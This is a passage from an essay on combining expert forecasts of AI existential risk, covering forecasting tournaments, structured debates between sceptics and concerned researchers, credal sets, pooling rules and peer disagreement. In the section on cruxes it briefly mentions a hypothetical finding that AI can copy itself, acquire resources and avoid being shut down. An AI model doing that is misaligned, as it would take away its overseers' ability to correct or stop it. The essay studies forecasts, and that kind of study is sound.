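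The effect of sharing depends largely on who influences whom. In a larger experiment with 1,360 people, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that group estimates improved when everyone had the same number of contacts, because people who were further off changed their answers more. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

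Talking in small groups has produced more accurate estimates. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The audience answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events, were 23% more accurate than people working alone.

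A 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues is closer to the problem of combining evidence, because people had to estimate likelihood ratios. They did best when they estimated privately, talked, and then estimated privately again. They did worst when they received written feedback without conversation, as in Delphi, contrary to the general pattern in Rowe and Wright's review.

Discussion often fails to bring out the evidence that matters most. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave group members different facts about several candidates, so that the group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. The groups mostly talked about what everybody already knew. A 2012 review of 65 such studies found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. An organiser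 who wants a group to discuss an engineer's unpublished results should therefore ask the engineer for them directly.

### The debates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Experts and superforecasters in the tournament had four months to persuade each other. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For the long-run questions, they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted the other participants' forecasts well.

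Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and the gap on AI extinction remained about eightfold. The format may partly explain this. In comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads could handle such complex topics. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

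In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say the result would be puzzling if participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views and felt freer to do so when no outcome would embarrass them. They report, in support, that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was, and learning that respected colleagues are less worried than expected is normally a reason to become less worried oneself.

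But extreme long-run forecasts aren't proof of bias. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after several decades should also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

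The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
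|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six cited policymakers' and the public's growing attention to AI, and only one cited historical evidence, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. So some of the small convergence would probably have happened without the project.

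Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. In a survey afterwards, each side's summary of the other's best arguments closely matched what the other side had written. The two sides also remained far apart on a milder disaster, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. Their medians were 1% and 32%.

### The search for cruxes

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and made quick forecasts on 33 and longer ones on four. For each crux, people estimated how likely it was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

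The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. We can follow its effect on one representative pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
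|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, roughly 5% smaller than the original. Most of the expected narrowing comes from Yael becoming less worried if the finding doesn't occur, and very little comes from Blake becoming more worried if it does.

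Some cruxes would be expected to push people apart. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The most informative crux for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The median sceptic's estimate would move to 1% if they did and to 0.02% if they didn't. Each side would treat a change of mind among people it trusts as a sign of good new evidence.

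These conditional forecasts are not very reliable. One crux was whether AI systems would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned participants' median probability of an existential catastrophe after such events was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which is lower than their estimate without any such warning. Rosenberg and colleagues also tested the cruxes one at a time, so several surprises together might close more of the gap.

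### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median year was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

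A survey near the end of the project asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in wellbeing:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' first three medians add up to more than 30% because medians for separate outcomes needn't add up.)

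The choice of average hardly matters for the thousand-year question. The mean and the logarithmic pool of 30% and 40% are both 35%, to the nearest percentage point. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the final medians of 0.12% and 20% have a mean of 10% and a logarithmic pool of 1.7%. The thousand-year question includes milder outcomes and covers a period nobody can forecast reliably, but the closer agreement on it suggests that the dispute is largely about how soon and how completely things could go wrong.

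The sceptics also took low probabilities seriously. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. If people already agree on policy, they don't need to settle on a single probability first.

### Why the disagreement lasts

One explanation is that the two sides started from different priors. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group with the many large animals that died out after a more intelligent species arrived. If both sides now had the same evidence and agreed on its strength, the roughly 200-fold difference between their final odds would come entirely from their priors. Sharing more evidence whose strength they agreed on wouldn't narrow it. External Bayesianity would then be a reason to use the logarithmic pool, but the result of 1.7% would be partly an average of priors.

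Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences in how people reason. One participant observed that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has four independent items, each with a 50% chance of happening, the first method gives a risk of 6% and the second gives 94%. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

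People who reason so differently will disagree about what new evidence shows. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The logarithmic pool then loses its advantage, and a reader who thinks one of the two outlooks is right, but can't tell which, has more reason to use the mean of 10%.

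*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Exchanging evidence can settle factual premises and help with causal ones, but it can't settle what counts as a catastrophe.

Distrust is another obstacle. Aumann's theorem applies only if people regard each other as rational, and the cruxes about people changing their minds suggest that many participants doubted the other side's judgement. Someone who thinks a colleague reasons badly has little reason to move towards that colleague's estimate. An organiser then has to decide how much weight to give each side. Each side would give itself most of the weight, and the tournament's short-term results don't show which deserves more, because experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

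Participants may also have had little new evidence to exchange. They spent most of their time on arguments, many of them already public. In other fields, researchers who work with their opponents can often run a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such projects had changed anyone's beliefs, and about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody can run a comparable study of extinction, although tests of AI models' abilities may settle some steps in the argument.

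If forecasters already share nearly all their evidence, there is little reason to extremize their average. Discussion leaves even less reason to, because it spreads any evidence that only some of them had.

The collaboration can't show which explanation matters most, and it probably understates how much ordinary experts would converge, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly and most had thought about the subject before. A survey of less committed researchers could be more informative if they gave private estimates before and after reading each other's reasons and unpublished evidence. Publishing both sets of estimates would show whether the average moved because people had learned something or because they had seen each other's numbers, especially if a comparison group saw only the numbers.

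## Should disagreement be reported as a set of probabilities?

After eight weeks of argument, the sceptics' and the concerned group's medians still differed by a factor of more than 100. A group this divided can report a credal set instead of a single number. A credal set represents an opinion with a set of probability functions rather than just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have coherent opinions about every event under discussion. When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately by Bayes' rule.

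An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any function in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the highest. For the invented panel of five, the lower probability of a catastrophe is 0.1% and the upper probability is 90%. The probability of no catastrophe therefore runs from 10% to 99.9%.

### The experts' answers or every compromise between them

The simplest credal set for a group contains only its members' own opinions. For the panel, these are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The convex hull of that set also contains every weighted average of the members' opinions, so on this yes/no question it contains every number from 0.1% to 90%. Both sets have the same lower and upper probabilities.

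Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, defend the convex hull with an argument from the philosopher Isaac Levi. In 1985 Levi distinguished the consensus that people may reach at the end of an inquiry from the common ground they need at its start. If one person believes a claim and another denies it, they can start by assuming neither the claim nor its denial. Levi thought that people with different probabilities should suspend judgement in the same way. The panel's members agree only that the risk is between 0.1% and 90%. If they all adopted the mean of 23.2%, they would be settling their dispute by bargaining before they had any new evidence.

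Levi included the weighted averages because each is a possible resolution of the conflict, and people who suspend judgement shouldn't rule out possible resolutions in advance. But this doesn't explain why only weighted averages qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* finds Levi's reasons unclear. The restriction matters when there are more than two outcomes. For the two earlier forecasters, who agreed on a 10% risk but not on which kind of catastrophe to expect, logarithmic pooling gives a risk of 6.25%. Every weighted average of their opinions gives 10%, so the convex hull excludes the logarithmic pool, even though many theorists would consider it a reasonable compromise.

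### What each set preserves

The convex hull's range for an event never extends beyond the members' answers, and it depends only on their answers about that event. Stewart and Ojea Quintana also prove that the convex hull is externally Bayesian, meaning that updating on shared evidence gives the same result before or after pooling. No single-number rule can have all three properties unless it always adopts one member's probabilities.

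We can see why with the earlier forecasters at 1% and 50%, whose average depended on whether they pooled before or after learning of a finding. Their convex hull, the range from 1% to 50%, becomes the range from 3.9% to 80% in either order. Updating changes the weights behind each average, but the set already contains the averages for all possible weights. *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, by Stewart and Ojea Quintana, extends the result to a form of Jeffrey conditioning.

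The convex hull doesn't preserve independence. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, give the example of two meteorologists who disagree about tomorrow's rain and about a biased coin:

| | Heads | Rain | Heads and rain | Rain if heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First meteorologist | 20% | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| Second meteorologist | 60% | 55% | 33% | 55% |
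| Equally weighted average | 40% | 47.5% | 20.5% | 51.3% |

Both meteorologists think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. But someone who adopted the average would have a reason to pay to see the coin land before forecasting rain, which Elkin and Wheeler call absurd. The convex hull contains this average, so it doesn't preserve the meteorologists' judgement of independence. It does preserve a weaker form of independence, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out, since the range for rain is 40% to 55% both before and after the toss.

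The set of the members' own opinions keeps all these properties, including independence, because it contains only opinions that members hold. Both functions in the meteorologists' set treat the coin and the rain as independent.

But people sometimes have reason to give up a shared judgement of independence. Elkin and Wheeler describe two urns with the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white balls and one red. One person is sure that most of the balls are red, and another is sure that most are white, so each treats draws from the two urns as independent. Once they discover their disagreement, a red ball from the first urn should make them both expect red from the second, because it suggests that the first person was right. Elkin and Wheeler therefore require a group to preserve independence only if its members still believe in it after learning that they disagree.

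Neither set combines the evidence that different people hold. If two forecasters each move from 10% to 25% because of separate findings, their credal set contains only 25%, although the findings together support 50%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept this, because a fact that only one member knows is not yet common ground. The group's total evidence could therefore support a probability higher than the set's upper probability.

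### One extreme answer

Suppose a sixth forecaster joins the panel and says 99.9%. The panel's range becomes 0.1% to 99.9%, which excludes almost nothing. The mean also rises, from 23.2% to 36%. In a larger panel, one extreme answer would move the mean less but could stretch the range just as far. If 1,000 people say 5% and one says 99.9%, the mean is 5.1% and the range is 5% to 99.9%.

Elkin and Pettigrew warn that an expert who knows the group will report a set can exploit this by submitting an extreme answer. Neither the plain set nor the convex hull lets the group give that expert less weight.

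An organiser could trim the most extreme answers. Removing one from each end of the six-person panel leaves a range of 1% to 90%, and removing two leaves 5% to 20%. But removing somebody's answer gives that person a weight of zero, so the organiser must again decide whose opinion counts. Trimming would also have removed the one person who looked up the virus's genetic sequence.

Robert Nau objected that this kind of set can only grow as more people join, whereas a larger group ought to be able to give a more precise answer. Stewart and Ojea Quintana replied that larger groups usually have less common ground, and that a group should become more precise by gathering evidence. Very strong evidence can narrow the range. If the five forecasters all learned of a finding that is 1,000 times more likely if no catastrophe is coming than if one is, their range would shrink from 0.1%–90% to about 0.0001%–0.9%.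 But the highest odds would still be about 9,000 times the lowest.

### Choosing a safety measure

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units. A safety measure that costs 10 units would prevent it, and a half-measure that costs 4 units would halve its probability. The table gives each forecaster's expected total cost, including any losses from a catastrophe:

| Forecaster's probability | Do nothing | Half-measure | Full measure |
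|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.05 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 90% | 90 | 49 | 10 |

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best according to at least one probability function in the set. If the set contains only the forecasters' own answers, the group may do nothing or buy the full measure, but it may not buy the half-measure, which no forecaster ranks first. Using the convex hull permits the half-measure as well, because the hull includes probabilities between 8% and 12%, for which the half-measure is best.

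Maximality, a more permissive rule that Peter Walley favoured, excludes an option only if a single alternative has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. The half-measure passes this test even with the plain set, because three forecasters prefer it to the full measure and the other two prefer it to doing nothing.

Under a worst-case rule called Γ-maximin, the group compares the worst expected result of each option across the set. These are costs of 90, 49 and 10 units, so the group buys the full measure. For this choice, the group acts as if the risk were 90%, however many people give lower figures. If the half-measure weren't available, the group would buy the full measure even at a price of 89 units, although four of its five members would pay at most 20. The convex hull gives the same result as the plain set here, because an option's worst expected result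 always occurs at one of the members' own opinions.

*The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* (Elkin, 2021) defends a precautionary principle about belief, which does not require the worst-case rule. Under this principle, policymakers should take every expert's view into account, not just the views of the most prominent. If two equally reliable experts give a 30% and a 90% chance that a treatment works, policymakers should hear both figures. Reporting only the 60% average would hide the disagreement and suggest that the evidence favours the treatment.

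That principle doesn't determine what to do. Elkin suggests two rules for acting on the set. One is the worst-case rule, and the other permits only what every expert considers best. On the AI panel, the second rule would permit nothing, not even doing nothing, because three members would do nothing and two would buy the full measure. A group that reports the full range could therefore buy the measure, reject it, or have no rule that settles the matter. Bradley, whose thesis applies credal sets to climate decisions, concludes that choices under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

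### Indecision and missed gains

E-admissibility and maximality often leave a group undecided, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from being indifferent. If the group were indifferent between doing nothing and buying the full measure, a small discount would lead it to buy. But cutting the price from 10 units to 9.5 leaves this group undecided, because the three most optimistic forecasters would still do nothing and the other two would still buy.

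Indecision can be costly when choices come in sequence. Chandler discusses an objection like this from Adam Elga. Suppose the panel knows it will be offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if there is a catastrophe and wins $15 if there isn't. The second wins $15 if there is a catastrophe and loses $10 if there isn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5, assuming winnings can still be collected after a catastrophe.

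The forecaster at 90% expects to lose money on the first bet, and the one at 0.1% expects to lose on the second. E-admissibility therefore allows the group to refuse each bet when it is offered, and the worst-case rule requires it to. The group could plan to take both, since every member prefers that to refusing both. But if it refuses the first, the second could lose money on its own, and the rules give the group no reason to take it. Anyone using a single probability would take at least one of the bets.

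### Evidence that widens the range

New evidence can make a credal set less precise, an effect called dilation. Suppose two forecasters both give a catastrophe a 10% chance, but disagree about what it would mean if an AI company delayed its next model. One thinks a delay is 90% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 10% likely otherwise, because the company would have found a serious danger. The other thinks a delay is 10% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 90% likely otherwise, because only a careful company would delay. After hearing the news, their probabilities are:

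| | Before the news | Delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| Range | 10% | 1.2% to 50% | 1.2% to 50% |

The range widens whatever the company does, which can make free information look harmful. Suppose the group uses the worst-case rule and can pay $80 for a ticket worth $100 if there is no catastrophe. Before the news, both members value the ticket at $90, so the group buys it. After the news, one of them values it at $50, so the group refuses. It would therefore pay up to $10 to decide before hearing the news. Someone with a single coherent probability function who updates by Bayes' rule never expects free information to make their decisions worse.

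Dilation is less strange if we look beyond the probability of a catastrophe. The forecasters disagreed about the company from the start, but their shared figure of 10% didn't show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the range for a single event leaves out part of what a credal set represents. Averaging would hide the disagreement even after the news. With equal weights, the linear pool of the forecasters' full opinions stays at 10% whether or not the company delays, although both forecasters think the news is strong evidence. The wider range describes the group better, but the group still has a reason to avoid the news under the worst-case rule.

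### Why nobody can score the range properly

Elkin and Pettigrew cite several proofs that no accuracy measure for credal sets can work like a proper score. Under any such measure, some sets will count as less accurate than an alternative when judged by their own probabilities.

A single yes/no question shows the difficulty. Suppose a new measure scores single probabilities as the Brier score does, and gives the range from 0.1% to 90% a penalty of 0.36 if a catastrophe happens. A forecast of 40% also gets 0.36 if a catastrophe happens, and gets 0.16 if one doesn't. If the range's penalty without a catastrophe is 0.16 or more, the 40% forecast never does worse than the range, so accuracy gives nobody a reason to report the range. If that penalty is below 0.16, somebody who is exactly 40% confident expects a better score from reporting the range, so the measure no longer rewards that person's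 honesty. The same problem arises if the range's penalty for a catastrophe is any other number between 0 and 1, because some single probability always gets the same penalty.

Jason Konek has proposed a way around these results, but according to Elkin and Pettigrew the technical details remain unfinished. One argument for linear pooling is that a group's members expect it to give the most accurate group credences, and for now no similar argument exists for sets of probabilities. The five forecasters can still be scored separately. The problem arises when the whole range is treated as a single opinion, whether of the group or of a reader who adopts it.

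### Disagreement, imprecision and percentile ranges

A range of 0.1% to 90% could describe five people with precise but conflicting credences, or one person who can't narrow their own credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second case with an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If people maximise expected winnings, no single coherent assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. A credal set in which the probability of blue ranges from zero to two thirds can fit both under the worst-case rule.

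Levi's argument concerns people who have considered the evidence and judge that it doesn't support an exact probability. They differ from people who have an exact credence but can't identify it by introspection, and from people whose exact credence is recorded only roughly by a survey.

If panellists are themselves imprecise, Stewart and Ojea Quintana suggest combining their sets of probabilities and then including all the weighted averages of the members. The resulting set doesn't show whether the imprecision came from individual panellists or from disagreement between them. Three people who each give a range of 2% to 20% would produce the same group range as three people who say exactly 2%, 10% and 20%, although the first three don't disagree at all. To distinguish imprecision from disagreement, a survey should ask each respondent for a range and publish the individual answers.

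A survey's interquartile range differs from a credal set because it contains only the middle half of the answers, such as the 14% to 50% in the Summit survey. Adding respondents tends to stabilise an interquartile range but can only widen a credal set. An interquartile range shows where typical answers lie, but the experts don't necessarily rule out figures beyond it, since up to half of them gave such figures. It also isn't a confidence interval for the median, which measures how much the median might differ with another sample of experts.

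Like medians, interquartile ranges can be incoherent when there are several outcomes. Suppose ten people consider ten outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Each person gives 91% to a different outcome and 1% to each of the others. Both quartiles are 1% for every outcome, but ten probabilities of 1% add up to only 10%. The credal set gives every outcome a range of 1% to 91%, and the probabilities in each of its functions add up to 100%.

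## Whose opinion is the average?

A survey's average could be the opinion of a typical respondent, of the respondents as a group, or of a reader who adopts it. It could also just summarize the answers without being anyone's opinion.

### The median expert

An average often matches no respondent's estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two AI researchers: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The mean of their answers is about 50%, which both would reject. On the invented panel of five, nobody gave the mean of 23.2% or the logarithmic pool of 6.1%.

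With an odd number of respondents, the median is always somebody's answer, but it may be a different person's on each question. In this invented example, each of the three experts is in the middle once:

| | Catastrophe from AI | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| Second expert | 10% | 12% | 83% |
| Third expert | 20% | 40% | 50% |
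| Median | 10% | 15% | 50% |

Dividing the first median by the second suggests that AI accounts for 67% of the risk, but the median share is 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this mistake in LEAP by calculating each respondent's share before taking the median. For rapid AI progress, the first two medians were 10% and 15%, and the median share was 67%, so the two methods happened to give the same result.

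The median LEAP expert also gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. One person who held both views would put the chance of an event by 2035 at 31%. The panel's median for 2035 could be higher or lower, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

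### When does a group believe something?

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a group to believe something. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes an "inflationary" approach that treats groups as having minds of their own, so that a group can believe something none of its members believes. Deflationary accounts identify the group's belief with some combination of its members' beliefs.

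Elkin and Pettigrew summarise two inflationary accounts of group belief. Raimo Tuomela holds that a group believes a claim largely because its operative members, the people who act on its behalf, jointly accept it. Margaret Gilbert holds instead that all the members must jointly commit to believing it as a body, and that they can only give up that commitment together.

The respondents to the AI Impacts survey meet neither condition, because they answered separately, accepted nothing together and chose nobody to act for them. Any of them can publicly reject the 5% median without breaking a promise to the others. But suppose the five forecasters on the invented panel form an advisory committee and agree to use 6.1% in everything it publishes. None of them believes that figure, yet it is the committee's view on both accounts. If one member wrote 90% into a committee report, the others could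 fairly object.

Deflationary accounts look more promising for a survey because they don't require an agreement. Alvin Goldman imagines 100 guards at the British Museum. Twenty have good reason to believe that Albert, another guard, is planning a theft, another twenty believe the same of Bernard, and another twenty of Cecil. A majority of 60 therefore believes that some guard is planning a theft. Jennifer Lackey objects that, by the same majority rule, the group also believes that Albert, Bernard and Cecil are all innocent, which undermines its belief that some guard is planning a theft.

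Averaging credences avoids the contradiction. If each of the 60 is certain that their own suspect is acting alone, and the other 40 are certain that there is no plot, the linear pool assigns a probability of 20% to each suspect's guilt and 60% to a planned theft. But the 60% still combines three incompatible beliefs about who is planning it. On Lackey's account, a group has a belief only if a significant share of its operative members hold it and their reasons fit together. For the belief to be justified, it must also survive full disclosure and discussion of the evidence. A p(doom) survey has no operative members and usually doesn't ask for reasons, so two people who both answer 10% may expect different catastrophes for conflicting reasons.

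*New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, a discussion of Lackey's work, doubts that conflicting reasons should always disqualify a group from having a belief. We might still want to say that an anti-vaccination group believes a vaccine doesn't work, even if its members' reasons clash. But people who fill in the same questionnaire, unlike the members of such a group, haven't joined anything.

Another account comes from Philip Pettit. In 2002 he and Christian List proved that no method of combining yes/no judgements can always give a consistent and complete set of group judgements while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Pettit's account of group belief lets the premises of an argument decide. As *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) sets it out, a group believes a conclusion if:

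- its operative members all know, and know that the others know, that the conclusion is true exactly when certain premises are
- each of them believes the conclusion exactly when they believe all the premises
- a majority of them believes each premise.

In the earlier panel of three, two members expected each step but only one expected both. The panel could therefore believe as a group that a catastrophe is coming, although most of its members don't. Survey respondents have never agreed on a list of premises, but a committee could, for example by adopting Carlsmith's six.

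Dietrich treats a group as a single agent with its own credences, and argues that a group whose credences don't follow Bayes' rule can be led into bets that guarantee a loss. A committee with a budget therefore has a good reason to choose its pooling rule carefully. The 1,321 people who answered AI Impacts' question have no joint budget, so nobody can exploit them as a group.

### Should a reader split the difference?

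Even if the average isn't the respondents' belief, a reader might be right to adopt it. Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, disagreement between epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should now be equally confident in the two answers. Neither may dismiss the other just for disagreeing, because that would rely on the calculation in dispute.

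According to Adam Elga's equal weight view, if you thought beforehand that you and a friend were equally likely to be right, finding out that you disagree is no evidence that you are the better judge.

In 2005, two years before Christensen's and Elga's papers, Thomas Kelly argued that someone who has reasoned correctly from the evidence can keep their opinion when a peer disagrees, because the two peers' verdicts cancel out. He later argued that the right response depends on the total evidence, which includes the original evidence and the peer's disagreement. Lackey's counterexample is a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. You should conclude that the colleague isn't your peer rather than become less sure of the sum.

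Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, in which unreliable witnesses answer as if by tossing a coin, can explain why. Suppose you were 99% sure that the colleague was reliable, and a reliable person would get this sum wrong one time in a million. After you heard the wrong answer, the probability that the colleague was reliable would be only 0.02%.

This reasoning is dangerous with p(doom) because nobody can check the answer the way they can check a sum. A reader who starts at 1% will tend to distrust the forecaster at 90%, and a reader who starts at 60% will tend to distrust the one at 0.1%, so each can dismiss whoever disagrees with them. Christensen's requirement prevents this because readers must judge the forecasters' reliability without relying on their own view of the risk.

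The debate also depends on whether a body of evidence supports only one rational credence. If it does, the sceptics at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20% can't both have judged the same evidence correctly. If it allows several, as the statistician Leonard Savage thought, both groups may be reasonable, in which case averaging their estimates doesn't correct an error.

Even the equal weight view, which is about who is more likely to be right, doesn't always lead to the mean. Two equally trusted doctors who independently favour the same dose can both become more confident, which couldn't happen if they averaged their probabilities. The view also applies to peers, and most survey respondents aren't one another's peers because they know different things.

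### Treating forecasts as data

The supra-Bayesian approach, which Peter Morris proposed in 1974 and Dennis Lindley later developed, treats experts' answers as data. An expert's probability expresses what the expert knows, but the person using it treats it as evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes Morris on this point: "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information". The reader starts from their own prior and asks how likely the experts' answers would be if a catastrophe were coming and if it weren't.

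Answering those questions takes a model of how experts err. In a simple one, the experts' log odds are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, around μ₁ if a catastrophe is coming and around μ₀ if not. If the n experts' errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

new log odds = prior log odds + n × (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² × (experts' average log odds − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2)

So the reader compares the experts' average with the midpoint between what they would expect in a dangerous world and in a safe one. Consider two readers of the invented panel, whose log odds average −2.73. Both readers start at 10% and set σ at 3, but they expect different things from AI experts:

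| | Typical answer expected if a catastrophe is coming | Typical answer expected if not | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 12% | 1.8% | 13% |
| Second reader | 50% | 12% | 1.6% |

The second reader expects AI experts to worry even in a safe world, and so finds the panel reassuring. The same five answers raise one reader's estimate and cut the other's by a factor of six. We would need experts' forecasts from before many earlier AI catastrophes and near misses to tell which reader has the better model.

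*Bayesian Ensembles* also distinguishes between information that the reader and the experts all have, information that only one expert has, and information that all the experts have but the reader lacks. The last kind can change the reader's mind even when the experts have nothing left to learn from each other.

Dietrich points out that this method gives the belief of an outside planner, not of the group. Someone who uses it can therefore say whose belief the number represents, but two people who read the same survey can reasonably reach different numbers.

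### Deferring to two experts at once

Most readers have no model of experts' errors, so they may prefer the simple policy of adopting an expert's probability when they hear from only one, and averaging the probabilities when they hear from two. In *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Gallow gives a short proof that this policy is incoherent for any fixed positive weights, unless the reader is certain that the experts will agree. Philip Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera published related results in 1995.

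Let A and B be the two experts' probabilities, which the reader hasn't heard yet, and let the weights be w and 1 − w, both above zero. Suppose the reader hears that A = a, so their credence is now a. If they are coherent, it must also equal the average they expect to adopt after hearing B:

a = w × a + (1 − w) × (expected value of B, given A = a)

So the expected value of B, given A = a, is a, and likewise the expected value of A, given B = b, is b. If the reader learns only one expert's forecast, that forecast must be their best guess at the other's.

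Now write E for the expected value before the reader has heard either expert. Because B averages a whenever A = a, E(AB) = E(A²). Because A averages b whenever B = b, E(AB) = E(B²). Therefore

E[(A − B)²] = E(A²) − 2E(AB) + E(B²) = 0

A square is never negative, so its expected value is zero only if A and B are certain to be equal.

The problem is easiest to see if each expert can say only 5% or 20%. When the first says 20%, the reader's expected value for the second's answer must also be 20%. The second can't say anything higher, so the reader must be certain that the second will say 20% too.

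Gallow considers letting the weights depend on the forecasts, but this doesn't always avoid the contradiction. In his example, a friend remembers that two weather forecasters both said "1/3", but not whether each meant the chance of rain or of no rain. Each forecaster's probability of rain is therefore either 1/3 or 2/3, and the contradiction arises even if the reader averages them only when the forecasters agree.

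Gallow would rather give up deferring to either forecaster alone. In one coherent set of credences, the reader gives rain a probability of 1/3 if both forecasters say 1/3, and 1/2 if they disagree. After hearing only one forecast of 1/3, the reader gives rain a probability of 5/12 rather than 1/3, because the other forecaster may say something different. Another option is to rank the experts, follow the first completely, and use the second only as a clue to what the first would say.

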